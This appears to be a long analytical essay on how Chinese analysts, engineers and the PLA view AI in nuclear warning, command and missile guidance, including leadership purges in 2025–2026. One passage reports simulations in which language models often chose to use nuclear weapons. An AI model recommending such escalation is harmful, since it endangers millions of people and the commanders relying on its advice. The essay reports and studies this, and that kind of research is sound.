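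This may work well for moving supplies or assigning aircraft to targets. In a nuclear war, a detail such as whether a strike would kill the only people able to order the enemy's forces to stop could matter more than the rest of the plan. Some of the probabilities would also be little better than guesses. Engineers can use tests to estimate how often a missile fails, but nobody has data on how an American president would react to the loss of a city.

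Missile designers want AI to help weapons reach their targets. Zhao Yinghai, who headed an AI research office at the state-owned China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, told *China Youth Daily* in 2018 that AI could help a missile's radar recognize targets despite interference, and help missiles coordinate and make decisions on their own. Two PLA analysts, Wen Lihao and Long Kun, wrote in 2020 that AI could make nuclear delivery systems more accurate and harder to jam or deceive. They were following an article published abroad the year before, so their view is not independent evidence.

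Recognizing a target matters most for missiles aimed at ships or vehicles, since cities and silos don't move. Evading defenses would matter more for China's deterrent. In the earlier invented example, 62 Chinese warheads survived an American attack. If missile defenses stopped half of them, 31 would get through. If AI helped China evade those defenses so that they stopped only a quarter, about 46 would get through. To get that many through without AI, China would need about 93 surviving warheads, and therefore a stockpile of roughly 930 instead of 620, a difference of 310 warheads.

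Unlike faster warning, this would strengthen retaliation without putting leaders under pressure to decide quickly. But the defender can use AI too, and it is unclear from the Chinese writing which side would benefit. Han expected AI to help missile defenses detect, track and prioritize incoming missiles, while another expert in the collection thought AI would have little effect on whether nuclear weapons got through.

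Wu and colleagues also thought it technically possible to build launchers with more autonomy. The obstacles they named were reliability, legal and moral objections, and whether the military would trust such launchers. A launcher that could move without waiting for orders might be harder to find, which may be why Zhang Dongdong lists autonomous platforms among the ways to reduce nuclear risk. Another Chinese author would forbid AI-enabled uncrewed systems from carrying nuclear weapons because people might lose control of the systems.

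The most ambitious hope is that AI will let China overtake the United States. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, as director of the CMC's Science and Technology Commission, urged the PLA to seize this chance for "overtaking on a curve", a Chinese expression that evokes a driver who can't pass on the straight but gets ahead at a bend. China might not need to match every American ship and aircraft if AI made some of them less important. In *China and AI-Military Integration*, a policy brief published in May by the Asia-Pacific Leadership Network, Yuan (2026) judges that China has not yet overtaken the United States in military AI but is rapidly narrowing the gap.

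Overtaking makes more sense in conventional than in nuclear war, because China could not disarm the United States even with the best AI. A more realistic aim would be to ensure that enough of China's own weapons survived.

| Writers | Affiliation or outlet | Expected benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and Zhu, 2018 | Tsinghua University | Better information about rivals; verification |
| Jia and Wang, 2020 | China Foreign Affairs University; Peking University | A steadier balance between great powers |
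| Zhang Dongdong, 2022 | Dalian Maritime University | Fewer misjudgments; stronger arms control |
| Several scholars, 2021 | *Journal of Intelligence* | Faster screening of warnings; options for commanders |
| Han Hongtao, 2022 | *National Defence Technology* | Faster detection; command networks that repair themselves |
| Zhao Yinghai, 2018 | State-owned missile developer | Better guidance and resistance to jamming |
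| Wen and Long, 2020 | PLA | Better command, guidance and missile defense |
| Wu and colleagues, 2020 | *Aerodynamic Missile Journal* | Faster detection; more autonomous launchers |

In this small group, the writers who expect AI to help keep the peace work at civilian universities, while those in the PLA, the missile industry and technical journals mostly describe how AI could improve weapons and command systems. Their jobs may explain much of the difference, since a missile journal is unlikely to publish an essay on trust between governments.

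### The shortage of nuclear training data

Almost all of these benefits depend on software working in a situation nobody has experienced. One Chinese observer cited in China Brief warned that nuclear AI would have few relevant examples to learn from and might produce unreliable results.

The problem extends to conventional war. A Chinese assessment in Su and Yuan's collection found too little data for AI to learn to interpret a battlefield, assign targets or advise commanders. The available data often lacked labels, which give the correct answers a program needs to learn from. According to the assessment, the algorithms for assessing threats had not been tested in combat, and the models were not reliable enough for practical use.

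Because of the shortage of data, it is easier to show that a warning program ignores harmless events than that it would detect a real attack. Engineers can use plenty of harmless events to train a program to avoid false alarms, but they have no data from a real attack, least of all one in which the enemy is also jamming radars and blinding satellites.

Simulated attacks can stand in for the missing real ones, but they include only what the simulation's designers imagine. If a program detected every one of 3,000 independent simulated attacks, a statistician could say with 95 percent confidence that it would miss fewer than one in 1,000 attacks of the same kind. That result would not show whether the program could detect an attack the designers had not thought of, and a competent enemy would look for one.

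As a remedy, one Chinese writer suggests using civilian resources and online military games to produce large amounts of training data. Another wants to train AI in many simulated battles with heavy electronic interference, so that it learns to recognize targets at different distances and against different backgrounds. The simulations could improve a missile's guidance, which engineers can then check in flight tests. Games are less convincing as preparation for a nuclear crisis, because players face no real losses and may take risks that a real leader would not.

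The most common answer is to let AI assist and leave the final decision to people. This helps because people can ask whether a warning makes political sense, as Petrov did, although they haven't experienced a nuclear attack either. To judge a warning this way, they need to know why the system raised the alarm. One Chinese author in the collection considers such an explanation as important as reliability, and thinks people are unlikely to believe an AI that can't explain its instructions.

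Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, suggests that AI's effect on stability may change as people gain knowledge and experience of these systems. This is a reasonable hope for maintenance, logistics and the filtering of everyday signals, where engineers can find and correct mistakes, but they cannot get the same practice with nuclear attacks.

### Have newer models changed minds?

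Most of the hopeful articles on AI and nuclear forces predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Today's language models can read intelligence reports, draft plans and answer a commander's questions in ordinary language, so the old idea of computer-generated options seems much closer to being practical.

Chinese analysts have recently written with enthusiasm about such tools. Deng Xiaolin and two co-authors asked how generative AI would empower future warfare in an article that Yuan cites from the first 2026 issue of *Military Digest*. Yuan draws on it to describe generative AI as core support for producing the information commanders need and keeping them aware of a changing battlefield. In March 2026, Li Teng and colleagues analyzed how AI could improve the whole military decision cycle, from sensing to action. As Yuan presents them, both articles are about warfare in general.

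Some of the enthusiasm is easy to discount. In *强军利器的人工智能技术* ("AI Technology as a Powerful Tool for Strengthening the Military"), Sun Bolin (2026), an adviser to the Chinese Association of Automation, quotes Xi's instructions on AI and manufacturing and says they apply equally to military affairs. Such an argument shows support for the leadership's priorities, but it doesn't show that a new model has passed a difficult test.

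Yuan finds that Chinese analysts still have relatively little trust in AI when it comes to nuclear weapons and stress the importance of human intervention. Yuan cites articles from December 2024 and February 2025 on the risks behind this distrust, including errors that nobody can predict or explain. Both appeared well after language models had become popular, so the new technology had not removed these authors' doubts.

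Yuan also reports general confidence that strategic stability will hold. This is weaker evidence about current opinion, because Yuan and Su reached the same conclusion in almost the same words in 2023. Yuan's list of AI's benefits for the PLA is also nearly unchanged, except that the wording on accuracy is more confident. The 2023 list included more efficient data processing and "perhaps even accuracy", while the 2026 list includes "ensuring its accuracy". Yuan's source for the newer list is a *PLA Daily* article from June 2022, so the change does not reflect better results from recent models.

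Yuan bases confidence in nuclear stability partly on the limited use of AI in nuclear forces so far, and partly on countries' efforts to harden, hide and duplicate their weapons. An analyst could share this confidence while expecting AI to do nothing useful for nuclear security. The confidence would be harder to justify if nuclear powers used AI more widely, and Yuan writes that the major ones are actively pursuing AI for NC3.

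Language models are trained on histories, memoirs, strategy papers and novels about nuclear war, which gives them far more material than a program that learns only from radar signals. This doesn't solve the problem of training data, because all of that material describes a war that never took place. In the King's College London simulations, the models often chose to use nuclear weapons, which suggests that their training may not have made them restrained. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) treats the fear of AI launching weapons as a distraction from more realistic threats. Even so, the simulations are directly relevant to the Chinese hope that AI will draw up options for commanders, who would be choosing from whatever the model proposed.

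## Who would accept the risks of AI in nuclear command, and who would resist them?

Chinese officials' expectations of AI don't determine whether they would use it. An officer might expect AI to improve missile warning but refuse to rely on it until it has been tested for years. A colleague might think AI makes nuclear war more likely and still want it in the warning system, because American forces are getting faster and China might otherwise react too late.

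*Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes in nine countries, unexpectedly found that people who saw greater risks in AI tended to support military AI more. The paper suggests that a military without AI may look unprepared, or that some people who call AI risky mainly mean that it is important. The study is from outside the nuclear field, covers ordinary citizens and shows only a correlation, so it can't show how Chinese generals think, but it is a good reason not to infer which policies people support from how much they fear AI.

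### Four positions

People are "concerned" if they expect AI mainly to harm China's security, and "optimistic" if they expect AI mainly to strengthen it. They are "risk-acceptant" if they would use AI in nuclear tasks despite its possible errors, and "risk-resistant" if those errors would deter them. Combining these two distinctions gives four positions.

| | Risk-acceptant | Risk-resistant |
|---|---|---|
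| Concerned | AI threatens China's deterrent, so China must use it too, even if it makes errors | AI threatens China's deterrent, and putting it into nuclear command would add to the danger |
| Optimistic | AI will strengthen China's nuclear forces, and its errors are a price worth paying | AI could strengthen China's nuclear forces, but China should wait until it is reliable |

The grid is only a way of sorting evidence. It is not based on a survey of Chinese officials, and no published study appears to have applied these four labels to China. In the closest survey, Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking Universities in April 2024, and 80 percent agreed that AI would do more good than harm for society. Some of these students may one day advise the government, but they were asked what they expected from AI in general, not whether they would accept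 its risks in weapons.

Each position has at least some support in Chinese writing. Engineers trying to automate missile warning come closest to being both optimistic about AI and willing to accept its risks. In *Experts Indicate Evolving Safeguards for Early Warning Counterstrike Posture*, Richter and Tom describe a design by researchers linked to the PLA's Korla missile test complex in Xinjiang. It combines data from several sensors to recognize ballistic missiles faster and with less human work.

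Jiang Guangshun and two colleagues are more guarded optimists. They wrote about using AI to improve air and missile defense, but warned that algorithms' results are not explainable enough and that AI's Achilles' heel is its vulnerability to software or hardware attacks. Bresnick (2024) covers their article in *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a study for CSET.

In July 2021, a *PLA Daily* writer warned that drone swarms could disarm China. According to Richter and Tom, the same writer argued against automating retaliation, citing nuclear false alarms in 1980 and 1983. Fear of a disarming attack therefore doesn't always make people willing to hand decisions to machines.

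### Why would someone who fears AI still use it?

A planner who expects the United States to try to disarm China might accept a system that raises more false alarms if it misses fewer attacks. A missed attack could destroy most of China's nuclear force before anyone gives an order. A false alarm is also dangerous, but someone may notice the mistake in time. The planner might even accept AI whose errors nobody fully understands if the alternative is a human staff that is too slow.

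China's move toward launch on warning strengthens this reasoning, because its leaders would then need an answer within minutes. The Jamestown Foundation's 2025 review of the Chinese debate concludes that this gives Beijing more reason to use AI to process warning data.

One text in Su and Yuan's collection comes close to this position. Its author expects AI-based warning to make false alarms and misjudgments much more likely, yet calls AI processing of nuclear intelligence "already the only way" for major nuclear powers to innovate in this work and gain an advantage. The author is predicting what nuclear powers will do, and doesn't say China should tolerate the extra false alarms.

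The fear of falling behind is easier to find in writing about military AI in general. Wang Li of China Electronics Technology Group, a state-owned company, described American plans to widen the military gap through technology and concluded that "China urgently needs to catch up" (quoted in *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI*). Most of the scholars Bresnick cites feared escalation and arms races, but they appeared to favor developing AI and related technologies because success would give the PLA its best chance of winning a future war.

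These scholars were concerned and willing to take risks, but mostly in conventional war. A commander can learn from losing some drones to bad software, but a government might not survive a mistaken nuclear launch. The scholars' willingness to accept errors on the battlefield is therefore weak evidence that they would accept them in missile warning.

### Do Chinese planners worry more about missed attacks than false alarms?

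Lora Saalman's *Fear of False Negatives* (2018) argues that Chinese analysts focus on the risk of missed attacks, or "false negatives", as opposed to false alarms, or "false positives". Her evidence was a preliminary review of 904 Chinese-language writings on AI and autonomy. According to Richter and Tom's summary, these writings concentrated on preventing false negatives, unlike the work of American military analysts.

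The writings came from universities, defense companies and military institutes, including a tactical weapons division of the China Academy of Launch Vehicle Technology and a department of China's National Defense University. Most were about improving existing equipment. Saalman described the uses they proposed as "relatively conservative" and noted that the writings lacked the sensational claims common in Western accounts of Chinese military AI.

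A sample of 904 texts is large, but it is better evidence of what Chinese engineers work on than of what nuclear planners fear. Other contributors came from an academy for armored forces and a fiber optics laboratory, whose work is not closely related to nuclear command. Sensor engineers also work on detecting faint or hidden targets, so they naturally write about missing them. If the American analysts were mainly studying policy, some of the contrast may reflect differences in profession rather than country.

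Some later evidence supports Saalman's argument. Richter and Tom note that the 2020 *Science of Military Strategy* calls for rapid response and for keeping land-based missiles on high alert, but barely mentions false alarms. In November 2025, China's National Defense University published praise for an official at the Rocket Force's equipment research academy who had removed security measures that slowed command and control.

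The praise is especially revealing because it concerns a safeguard that someone actually gave up for speed. But the praise is not about AI, and removing a slow or redundant step does not necessarily make an accidental launch more likely.

Zhou Bo, a retired PLA senior colonel at Tsinghua, by contrast, argued in a 2024 article that false alarms would become more likely if all the major powers raised the readiness of their nuclear forces. Zhou was criticizing American policy, but Richter and Tom read the article as an indirect criticism of China's posture.

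Chinese engineers also work on reducing false alarms. Li Wenjie and colleagues, some of them at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy, studied what causes false alarms in infrared warning satellites and in 2020 reviewed ways to suppress them. In 2021 Liu Hongliang and two co-authors proposed combining several scans of a possible target to reduce false alarms. These studies show that the PLA doesn't simply ignore the problem, but not that it fears false alarms more than missed attacks. Software that rejects harmless signals also lets operators make their sensors more sensitive, and so miss fewer attacks, without being overwhelmed by alerts.

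Richter and Tom offer a way to reconcile the evidence. They think the PLA wants to reduce false alarms through better technology, without adding rules that would slow its response. They are referring to "dual phenomenology", a rule that requires two different kinds of sensor to confirm an attack before a country retaliates.

Requiring two sensors to agree before reporting an attack reduces false alarms but increases missed attacks. Suppose a satellite and a radar each wrongly report an attack on one day in 1,000 and each miss one attack in 100, for unrelated reasons. If both must agree, false alarms fall to about one day in a million, but missed attacks rise to about two in 100. A planner who mainly fears missing an attack therefore has a reason to dislike the rule.

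Chinese researchers are interested in data fusion, in which software combines measurements from several sensors into a single result. This can be faster and can keep working if one sensor fails. But an officer who receives only the combined result can't tell whether the satellite and the radar each detected a missile or the software gave too much weight to one faulty signal.

Richter and Tom conclude that China is probably not prioritizing strict dual confirmation, but they acknowledge that their confidence is not high. They would change their view if they saw, for example, separate algorithms for each type of sensor or more discussion among leaders of false alarms. Few such signs have appeared in public, but this is only weak evidence for their conclusion because China would have good reason to keep its rules for confirming an attack secret.

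Saalman's argument is therefore a plausible account of research priorities and the PLA's interest in speed, but it is much less certain as a prediction of what the CMC would do with an unconfirmed warning.

### What makes Chinese experts hold back?

Bresnick's study gives the fullest picture of Chinese doubts about military AI. Bresnick searched the academic database CNKI for articles that linked AI or machine learning with weapons, deterrence or strategic stability, and found 130 relevant articles from 2020 to 2022. Of these, 59 discussed barriers to developing and using the technology. PLA authors wrote 20 of the 59, defense industry researchers 16 and academics at civilian universities 12. The remaining 11 were by writers with other affiliations or none listed.

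One of the main complaints was a lack of usable data. Writers at the Dalian Naval Academy said that the military keeps some data on paper and seldom digitizes it, so other units can't use it to train their systems. China also has little combat data, because it has not fought a war in more than four decades and its exercises lack the scale and intensity of combat. Even a war might not solve the problem, because confusion and enemy deception would make it hard to label the data correctly.

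Many authors also doubted the networks that AI would depend on. They worried about hacking, data tampering and poor connections. Some military data links are old, expensive and fragile, and drones produce more video than links can easily carry. Underwater drones may be unable to communicate over long distances.

Some authors also questioned whether AI is trustworthy. Bresnick gives 20 examples of such concerns, eight of them about explainability, meaning whether people can find out why a system reached its conclusion. Two articles from 2022, one of them by Han Hongtao, applied this concern directly to nuclear command or early warning. Other authors feared that people would rely on AI too much and escalate a conflict by accident.

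Testing could build trust, but the authors thought China's testing was inadequate. Nobody can test an autonomous weapon in every situation it might face, and tests can be expensive or dangerous. The PLA also lacked common testing standards. Several authors wanted engineers to test each component and then the whole system, because a drone that works alone may fail in a swarm.

Not all of these complaints amount to resistance. An engineer who complains about poor data usually wants better data, and many of the writers proposed remedies such as simulations, methods that learn from few examples, and partnerships with commercial firms. Explicit calls for restraint seem rarer. Ma Zhixuan urged caution in applying military AI, and Du Jin wanted it restricted because people might be unable to control it.

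Bresnick also counted recommendations as signs of weakness in the PLA, because openly criticizing it can damage a career. Some of the recommendations, however, may just be requests for funds.

Much of the resistance in these articles is therefore conditional and might fade once the technology works. The sample ends in 2022, and AI has since become far more capable, which weakens the objection that it can handle only narrow tasks. These advances do less to address concerns about combat data and insecure networks, and Yuan's more recent sources show that doubts about AI in nuclear command have continued.

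### Would the Party let a machine decide?

Even if the software worked perfectly, there would still be a political reason to resist it. The Communist Party wants the armed forces to obey it, and under China's "chairman responsibility system", only the chairman of the CMC, who also heads the Party, can order a nuclear launch. A machine that could launch nuclear weapons would take the most important military decision away from the Party's leader. AI Frontiers argues that authoritarian leaders are even less willing than others to hand over such decisions.

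An automated launch system would also give power to whoever wrote its software, chose its training data or managed to hack it. A leader who worries that generals might be disloyal would have similar reasons to worry about the programmers.

The Party's control reaches well below the chairman, as political officers share authority with commanders in PLA units. The analyst Larry Wortzel expects the PLA to adopt AI in its own way rather than simply copy the United States, because of this dual command structure, its emphasis on political control and its lack of combat experience (The Washington Times, 2025).

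The argument about Party control is persuasive for the launch decision. It fits Xi's promise in Lima, as well as Richter and Tom's judgment that China is unlikely to keep an automated retaliation system. But it applies less well to the steps before that decision. Software that sorts radar signals doesn't openly take power from anyone, so a leader may not see it as a threat to political control.

The leadership's wish for control could even make AI more attractive. *AI and the PLA's New Revolution in Military Affairs* (Nouwens, 2025) lists political risk among the obstacles to AI-enabled command, but also suggests that continuing corruption among senior officers could lead the leadership to seek such systems as a way around disloyalty. Software can't be bribed, and it could send Beijing information that a commander might prefer to hide.

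Nouwens presents this as a possibility and expects AI-enabled command only in the distant future. If it happened, the leadership could keep the launch decision for itself while using AI to replace or monitor the people below it. The same leader would then accept the risks of AI in much of what leads up to the final decision while resisting them in the decision itself.

### Does the grid hold up?

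Many Chinese authors don't fit neatly into one position. Zhang Dongdong, Han Hongtao, Wu Xiaolong's team, and Jia and Wang all expected benefits from AI, but Bresnick's endnotes cite the same four articles for AI's weaknesses. Similarly, Richter and Tom cite a *Foreign Affairs Review* article by Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun for the hope that AI can recognize false alarms, while Bresnick cites it for the danger of relying on AI too much.

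| Article | Expected benefit | Doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang Dongdong, 2022 | Fewer misjudgments of warnings | AI is still unreliable and unpredictable |
| Han Hongtao, 2022 | Faster recognition of an attack | Poor explainability is risky in nuclear systems |
| Wu and colleagues, 2020 | Faster detection and more autonomous launchers | Unpredictable AI makes accidents more likely |
| Jia and Wang, 2020 | A steadier balance between great powers | AI is useful only for narrow tasks, at least for now |
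| Zhang Huang and Du Yanyun, 2022 | Better separation of real and false warnings | Overreliance could cause unintended escalation |

Saalman's 2026 survey shows that Chen and Zhu's 2018 report likewise contains both hopes and fears. A good article on a new technology usually discusses both its benefits and its dangers, so such a mix is not a contradiction. But because a researcher could place the same article in different cells by quoting different pages, counting the articles in each cell would produce misleading numbers.

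Positions also depend on the task AI would perform. Saltini (2023), in *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, found Chinese experts who saw uses for AI in early warning, reconnaissance, decision support, weapons delivery and secure communications. Yet Su and Yuan report that the policy experts, academics and PLA officers they read generally agree that AI should only assist with command at the strategic level, and that people should keep the final decision even if AI improves rapidly. Almost every published author therefore resists the risks of using AI in the launch decision, and they differ mainly over its use in the steps before it.

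The grid is most useful when applied to one task at a time. An analyst might accept AI's errors when planning the route of a missile truck, want a person to check every missile warning, and reject any automatic launch. Calling that analyst "risk-resistant" would hide these differences, which matter most for nuclear planning.

Willingness can also change under pressure. Saltini reports on crisis exercises in which experts from the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, including China, considered AI in nuclear command. Many participants went back to traditional systems for warning and data analysis. They also seemed more willing to trust AI's advice when it matched their existing beliefs. Experts in an exercise face far less pressure than a leader in a real crisis, but the results suggest that opinions published in journals may not predict behavior.

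The evidence for the four positions is uneven. Concerned and risk-resistant authors are the easiest to find, partly because the government supports human control, which makes it safe to publish opposition to automatic launch. Guarded optimists are also well represented in Bresnick's sample, although many wrote about conventional weapons. The main evidence for the optimistic and risk-acceptant position is engineering work, but engineers who design a faster warning system don't necessarily support launching missiles based on its warnings.

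The concerned and risk-acceptant position could matter most in a crisis, but the evidence that anyone holds it is the most indirect. That evidence consists of the subjects engineers study, the PLA's emphasis on speed, and general calls to catch up with the United States. None of the texts described here contains an explicit argument that China should tolerate more false nuclear alarms to miss fewer attacks. A planner who believed this would have little reason to publish it, since it would worry foreign governments and be hard to reconcile with China's promise of no first use.

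## Is China's top leadership divided over military AI?

Xi Jinping has told China's armed forces to use more AI and has told foreign leaders that people must keep control of it. No other senior leader has openly disagreed with either position. But their silence is weak evidence of unity, because the Party has removed five of the seven members of the Central Military Commission since 2023, and the officers who remain have good reason to keep any doubts private.

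### What has Xi told the armed forces?

On July 30, 2026, Xi led a study session on military modernization for the Politburo, the two dozen or so officials at the top of the Party. According to Xinhua's *Xi stresses political guidance, innovation in military modernization* (2026), Sun Zheng of the CMC's strategic planning office gave a lecture, and Xi then called for more military use of "unmanned intelligent technologies" and better information networks, in order to "gradually establish an intelligent military system". He also wanted rigorous testing under combat conditions.

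In Xinhua's longer Chinese report, Xi discussed Party control before technology. He said political work affects the direction of military modernization, and that "the gun" must always obey the Party. He also called for more ideological training, more anti-corruption work and closer supervision of major projects.

Xi did not list any uses for AI. Neither report mentions nuclear weapons, missile warning, software errors or human control of weapons.

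The word "gradually" may suggest patience, since in 2022 Xi wanted to "speed up" work on unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities, though building a whole military system also takes longer than developing particular weapons. In the same speech, Xi also told the PLA to meet the goals for its 2027 centenary on time. According to a summary by the China specialist Andrew Erickson (2025), the Pentagon's 2025 report traces those goals to an expanded CMC meeting in late 2019.

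When Xi met Trump in September and November, he spoke instead about preventing the misuse of AI and keeping it under human control. The two messages are compatible, because a military with many drones and commanders who obey the Party would be consistent with everything Xi said to either audience.

The Chinese report also says that Politburo members discussed the lecture, but it doesn't include anything they said. The public would not know if one of them had asked whether AI was safe enough for nuclear forces.

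### Who is left on the Central Military Commission?

On January 24, 2026, China's Defense Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia, a vice chairman of the CMC, and Liu Zhenli, chief of staff of its Joint Staff Department. On August 28 the legislature removed both from the state CMC. The Party has its own CMC, but the two function as one institution, as AsiaOne's *China removes 2 top generals from supreme military command body* (2026) explains. The Politburo expelled both men from the Party and the military on September 21.

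The Party most recently expelled two other members, He Weidong and Miao Hua, in October 2025. *Military Purges at China’s Fourth Plenum Have Implications for Readiness* (2025), by the American research organization CNA, notes that Zhang Shengmin was the only officer promoted at that month's Party meeting.

| CMC member chosen in 2022 | Post | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Xi Jinping | Chairman | Still in office |
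| Zhang Youxia | Vice chairman | Expulsion from the Party, September 2026 |
| He Weidong | Vice chairman | Expulsion, October 2025 |
| Li Shangfu | Defense minister from 2023 | Dismissal in 2023, expulsion in 2024 |
| Liu Zhenli | Chief of staff, Joint Staff Department | Expulsion, September 2026 |
| Miao Hua | Director, Political Work Department | Expulsion, October 2025 |
| Zhang Shengmin | Head of military discipline | Vice chairman since October 2025 |

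At its October 2026 meeting, the Party's Central Committee added Zhang Shengmin to the Politburo. He was still the only member of the Central Military Commission besides Xi, according to the Associated Press report *China elevates a military general to Politburo, seeks to strengthen party discipline* (ABC News, 2026). Caixin's *五中全会人事调整一览* (2026), a summary of the meeting's personnel changes, lists him as a Rocket Force general. He is also a deputy head of the Party's main discipline commission. His rank suggests some familiarity with missile units, but he has spent recent years enforcing discipline among officers, and his views on AI are not public.

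The same meeting confirmed the expulsion of 33 officials from the Party, 24 of them full Central Committee members, and a lesser punishment for one other. Sing Tao Daily's *中共五中全會閉幕 張升民增選為政治局委員 34名中委及候補中委被撤銷* (2026) lists all 34, including 16 military officers. The list also includes Yu Jianfeng, former head of the state nuclear company, Yuan Jie, former head of one of the main missile makers, and Liu Jianchao, formerly one of the Party's leading diplomats. The purge removed people from the military, the arms industry and diplomacy, so it doesn't look like a victory for any one of them over the others.

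Xi has filled some of the gaps. On July 3 he promoted Zhang Shuguang, the new head of military discipline, and Wang Gang, the air force commander, to full general (CCTV's *中央军委举行晋升上将军衔仪式* (2026)). The Strategist's *With the promotion of new generals, Xi prioritises internal control* interprets the promotions as a sign that Xi considers control within the PLA the most urgent task. In August, *What China's new PLA leaders reveal about Xi's unfinished military rebuild* (2026), by the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reported that acting or unconfirmed officers appeared to hold many other senior posts.

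By November observers had also identified the new theater commanders from insignia and the seating plan at a meeting in Beijing, according to The Star's *China’s new PLA theatre chiefs identified as anti-corruption drive clears ranks* (2026). These officers could matter a great deal, because their headquarters probably collect the data the CMC would use to learn of a missile attack. But since outsiders had to infer even the commanders' identities, they have little chance of learning what the commanders think of warning software.

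The Rocket Force has gone through even more upheaval. In 2023 Beijing replaced its commander and political commissar after investigators detained or questioned senior missile officers. The new commander, Wang Houbin, came from the navy (South China Morning Post's *China names General Wang Houbin as new PLA Rocket Force chief*). In October 2025 the Defense Ministry announced the expulsion of Wang, He Weidong and Miao Hua.

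Xi's choice of a naval officer suggests that he wanted someone without ties to the existing Rocket Force leadership, even if that meant less experience. According to Erickson, the Pentagon thinks the purges are destabilizing in the near term but could lead to a more effective nuclear force if they fix the underlying problems.

### Did a dispute over AI cause the removals?

Neither the official notices nor the main outside analyses connect the removals to a dispute over AI or nuclear policy. The September announcement, *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (China Military, 2026), mentions only serious violations of discipline and law.

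The closest thing to a policy dispute is a disagreement over timing. *Zhang Youxia's Differences with Xi Jinping Led to His Purge* (Tang, 2026) argues that official statements point to differences with Xi over the PLA's development and training, and even to open resistance. Zhang's timetable for training the services to fight together didn't match Xi's. A follow-up article, *More Information Links Zhang Youxia's Purge to 2027 Preparations* (Tang, 2026), reports that the *PLA Daily* tied the case to the 2027 goals and accused both generals of harming the development of combat capability.

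A general who thought the PLA was moving too fast might have thought the same about its adoption of AI, which depends on the services sharing data and training together, but this is speculation. The *PLA Daily* was also not a neutral source, because once the Party has decided to remove a general, its newspapers have a strong reason to blame him for slow progress.

The *Wall Street Journal* reported that an internal briefing accused Zhang of leaking information about China's nuclear weapons program to the United States and taking bribes, according to a Carnegie Endowment newsletter (2026). The alleged conduct would be espionage and corruption, not a disagreement about how to use the weapons. The accusation may also be false. Bishop (2026), in *Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli case*, warns that what the Party tells its own officials is not always true.

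Other analysts look to Xi's relations with his generals to explain Zhang's removal. RSIS's *What Zhang Youxia’s Purge Could Mean for China’s 21st Party Congress* (2026) finds hints in the official language that Zhang had built a faction. In *Zhang Youxia’s Road(s) to Removal Under Xi* (2026), Erickson suggests that Zhang's power, connections and initiative had become too threatening to Xi. These explanations can all be partly right. A general with loyal followers is more dangerous to Xi if he also resists Xi's timetable, and corruption charges are a convenient way to remove him.

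The purge also makes future disagreement harder to see. RSIS expects it to spread mistrust and anxiety through the Party and the state. Officers who saw a vice chairman purged after a dispute over training schedules are unlikely to question a favored AI project in print.

Suppose an observer initially thinks that China's top leaders are equally likely to be divided or united over military AI, and that a division would have a one in ten chance of becoming public. If no division becomes public, the observer should lower the estimated chance of a division only from 50 to 47 percent.

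### How does Xi make nuclear decisions?

*Political Drivers of China's Changing Nuclear Policy* (Zhao, 2024), a Carnegie Endowment study, gives the fullest account of nuclear policymaking under Xi. Tong Zhao, who worked for Carnegie in Beijing before moving to Washington, argues that Xi has concentrated power at the top but still leaves officials a lot of room to settle the details.

Chinese leaders usually give only general directions on defense, so officials must work out what Xi wants. Because Xi demands "absolute loyalty", proposing more than he expects is safer for them than proposing less. His support for a stronger nuclear force also protects the PLA from outside scrutiny when it turns his wishes into plans. Experts then praise the results, which makes Xi's original view look correct.

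Zhao cites the Rocket Force's language as an example. For decades Chinese officials described nuclear weapons as a deterrent and criticized the United States for planning to fight with them. Since 2017 the Rocket Force has increasingly used slogans about fighting and winning wars, even though Chinese experts have hardly discussed what it would mean to win a nuclear war. Zhao thinks the Rocket Force may be using the slogans to show its loyalty after Xi told the whole military to prepare for combat, and he warns against treating them as proof of a new doctrine.

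Some of the PLA's enthusiasm for AI may have the same cause. When Xi asks for an "intelligent military system", the officer in charge of a warning center has to decide whether that includes missile warning. If Zhao is right, proposing an ambitious system would be better for the officer's career than arguing for an exception. The PLA could then automate more of the warning process than Xi had considered, even if no leader had argued for it. The launch decision is different, because an officer who proposed automating it would be proposing to take power away from Xi.

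Zhao also argues that military need alone can't explain China's nuclear buildup. China didn't greatly expand its forces after Ronald Reagan announced a missile defense program in 1983, or after George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty limiting such defenses in 2002. And if missile defense were China's main worry, better decoys or more maneuverable missiles would counter it more cheaply than hundreds of silos. Zhao concludes that Xi wants a larger arsenal mainly so that Washington will treat China as an equal and accept its political system.

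This matters for AI because a leader who builds weapons for political effect may pay less attention to technical objections. If fear of American counterforce drives the buildup, as the nuclear policy researcher Hui Zhang argues, Xi has more reason to listen when engineers say a warning system is unreliable. The two explanations can also be combined, and Zhao himself considers insecurity and ambition "two sides of the same coin" in Beijing's thinking.

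Zhao's account has some weaknesses as evidence about AI. It is mainly about the size and purpose of the arsenal, and it came out in July 2024, before the Lima meeting and most of the removals from the CMC. It relies partly on private conversations with Chinese experts, which readers can't check, and experts who have lost influence may be inclined to see the resulting policy as poorly thought out. Still, its central claim about loyalty has become more plausible since 2024, as the consequences of displeasing Xi have become more obvious.

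### Why have nuclear experts lost influence?

In the early decades of China's nuclear program, leading weapons scientists could speak directly to the country's leaders. Many later met foreign scientists to discuss arms control, and some of the most senior came to favor restraint. Under Deng Xiaoping, who put economic growth ahead of military spending, China accepted limits on the size of its force and chose not to deploy the neutron bomb.

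According to Zhao, these scientists now have less influence and the military has more. Around 2016, Chinese experts held a modest debate about whether to expand the nuclear force, but Xi's interest in a stronger force made the debate irrelevant. When officials considered building large numbers of silos, some senior civilian experts doubted the plan because they worried about its effect on stability, especially if each missile carried several warheads. The military's view prevailed, and the doubters eventually went quiet.

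Many other experts didn't know there was anything to debate. Shortly before foreign researchers found the new silo fields in satellite images, senior Chinese experts, including military ones, were still arguing that China's deterrent was largely credible. Many Chinese scholars of general security policy dismissed the discovery as Western disinformation. Stricter secrecy rules had cut them off from official discussions, and some had become reluctant to share even public information with each other.

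The PLA could likewise be using AI today in ways that published Chinese experts don't know about. A professor who writes that people should confirm every missile warning may not know whether the Rocket Force already requires this or has dropped the requirement.

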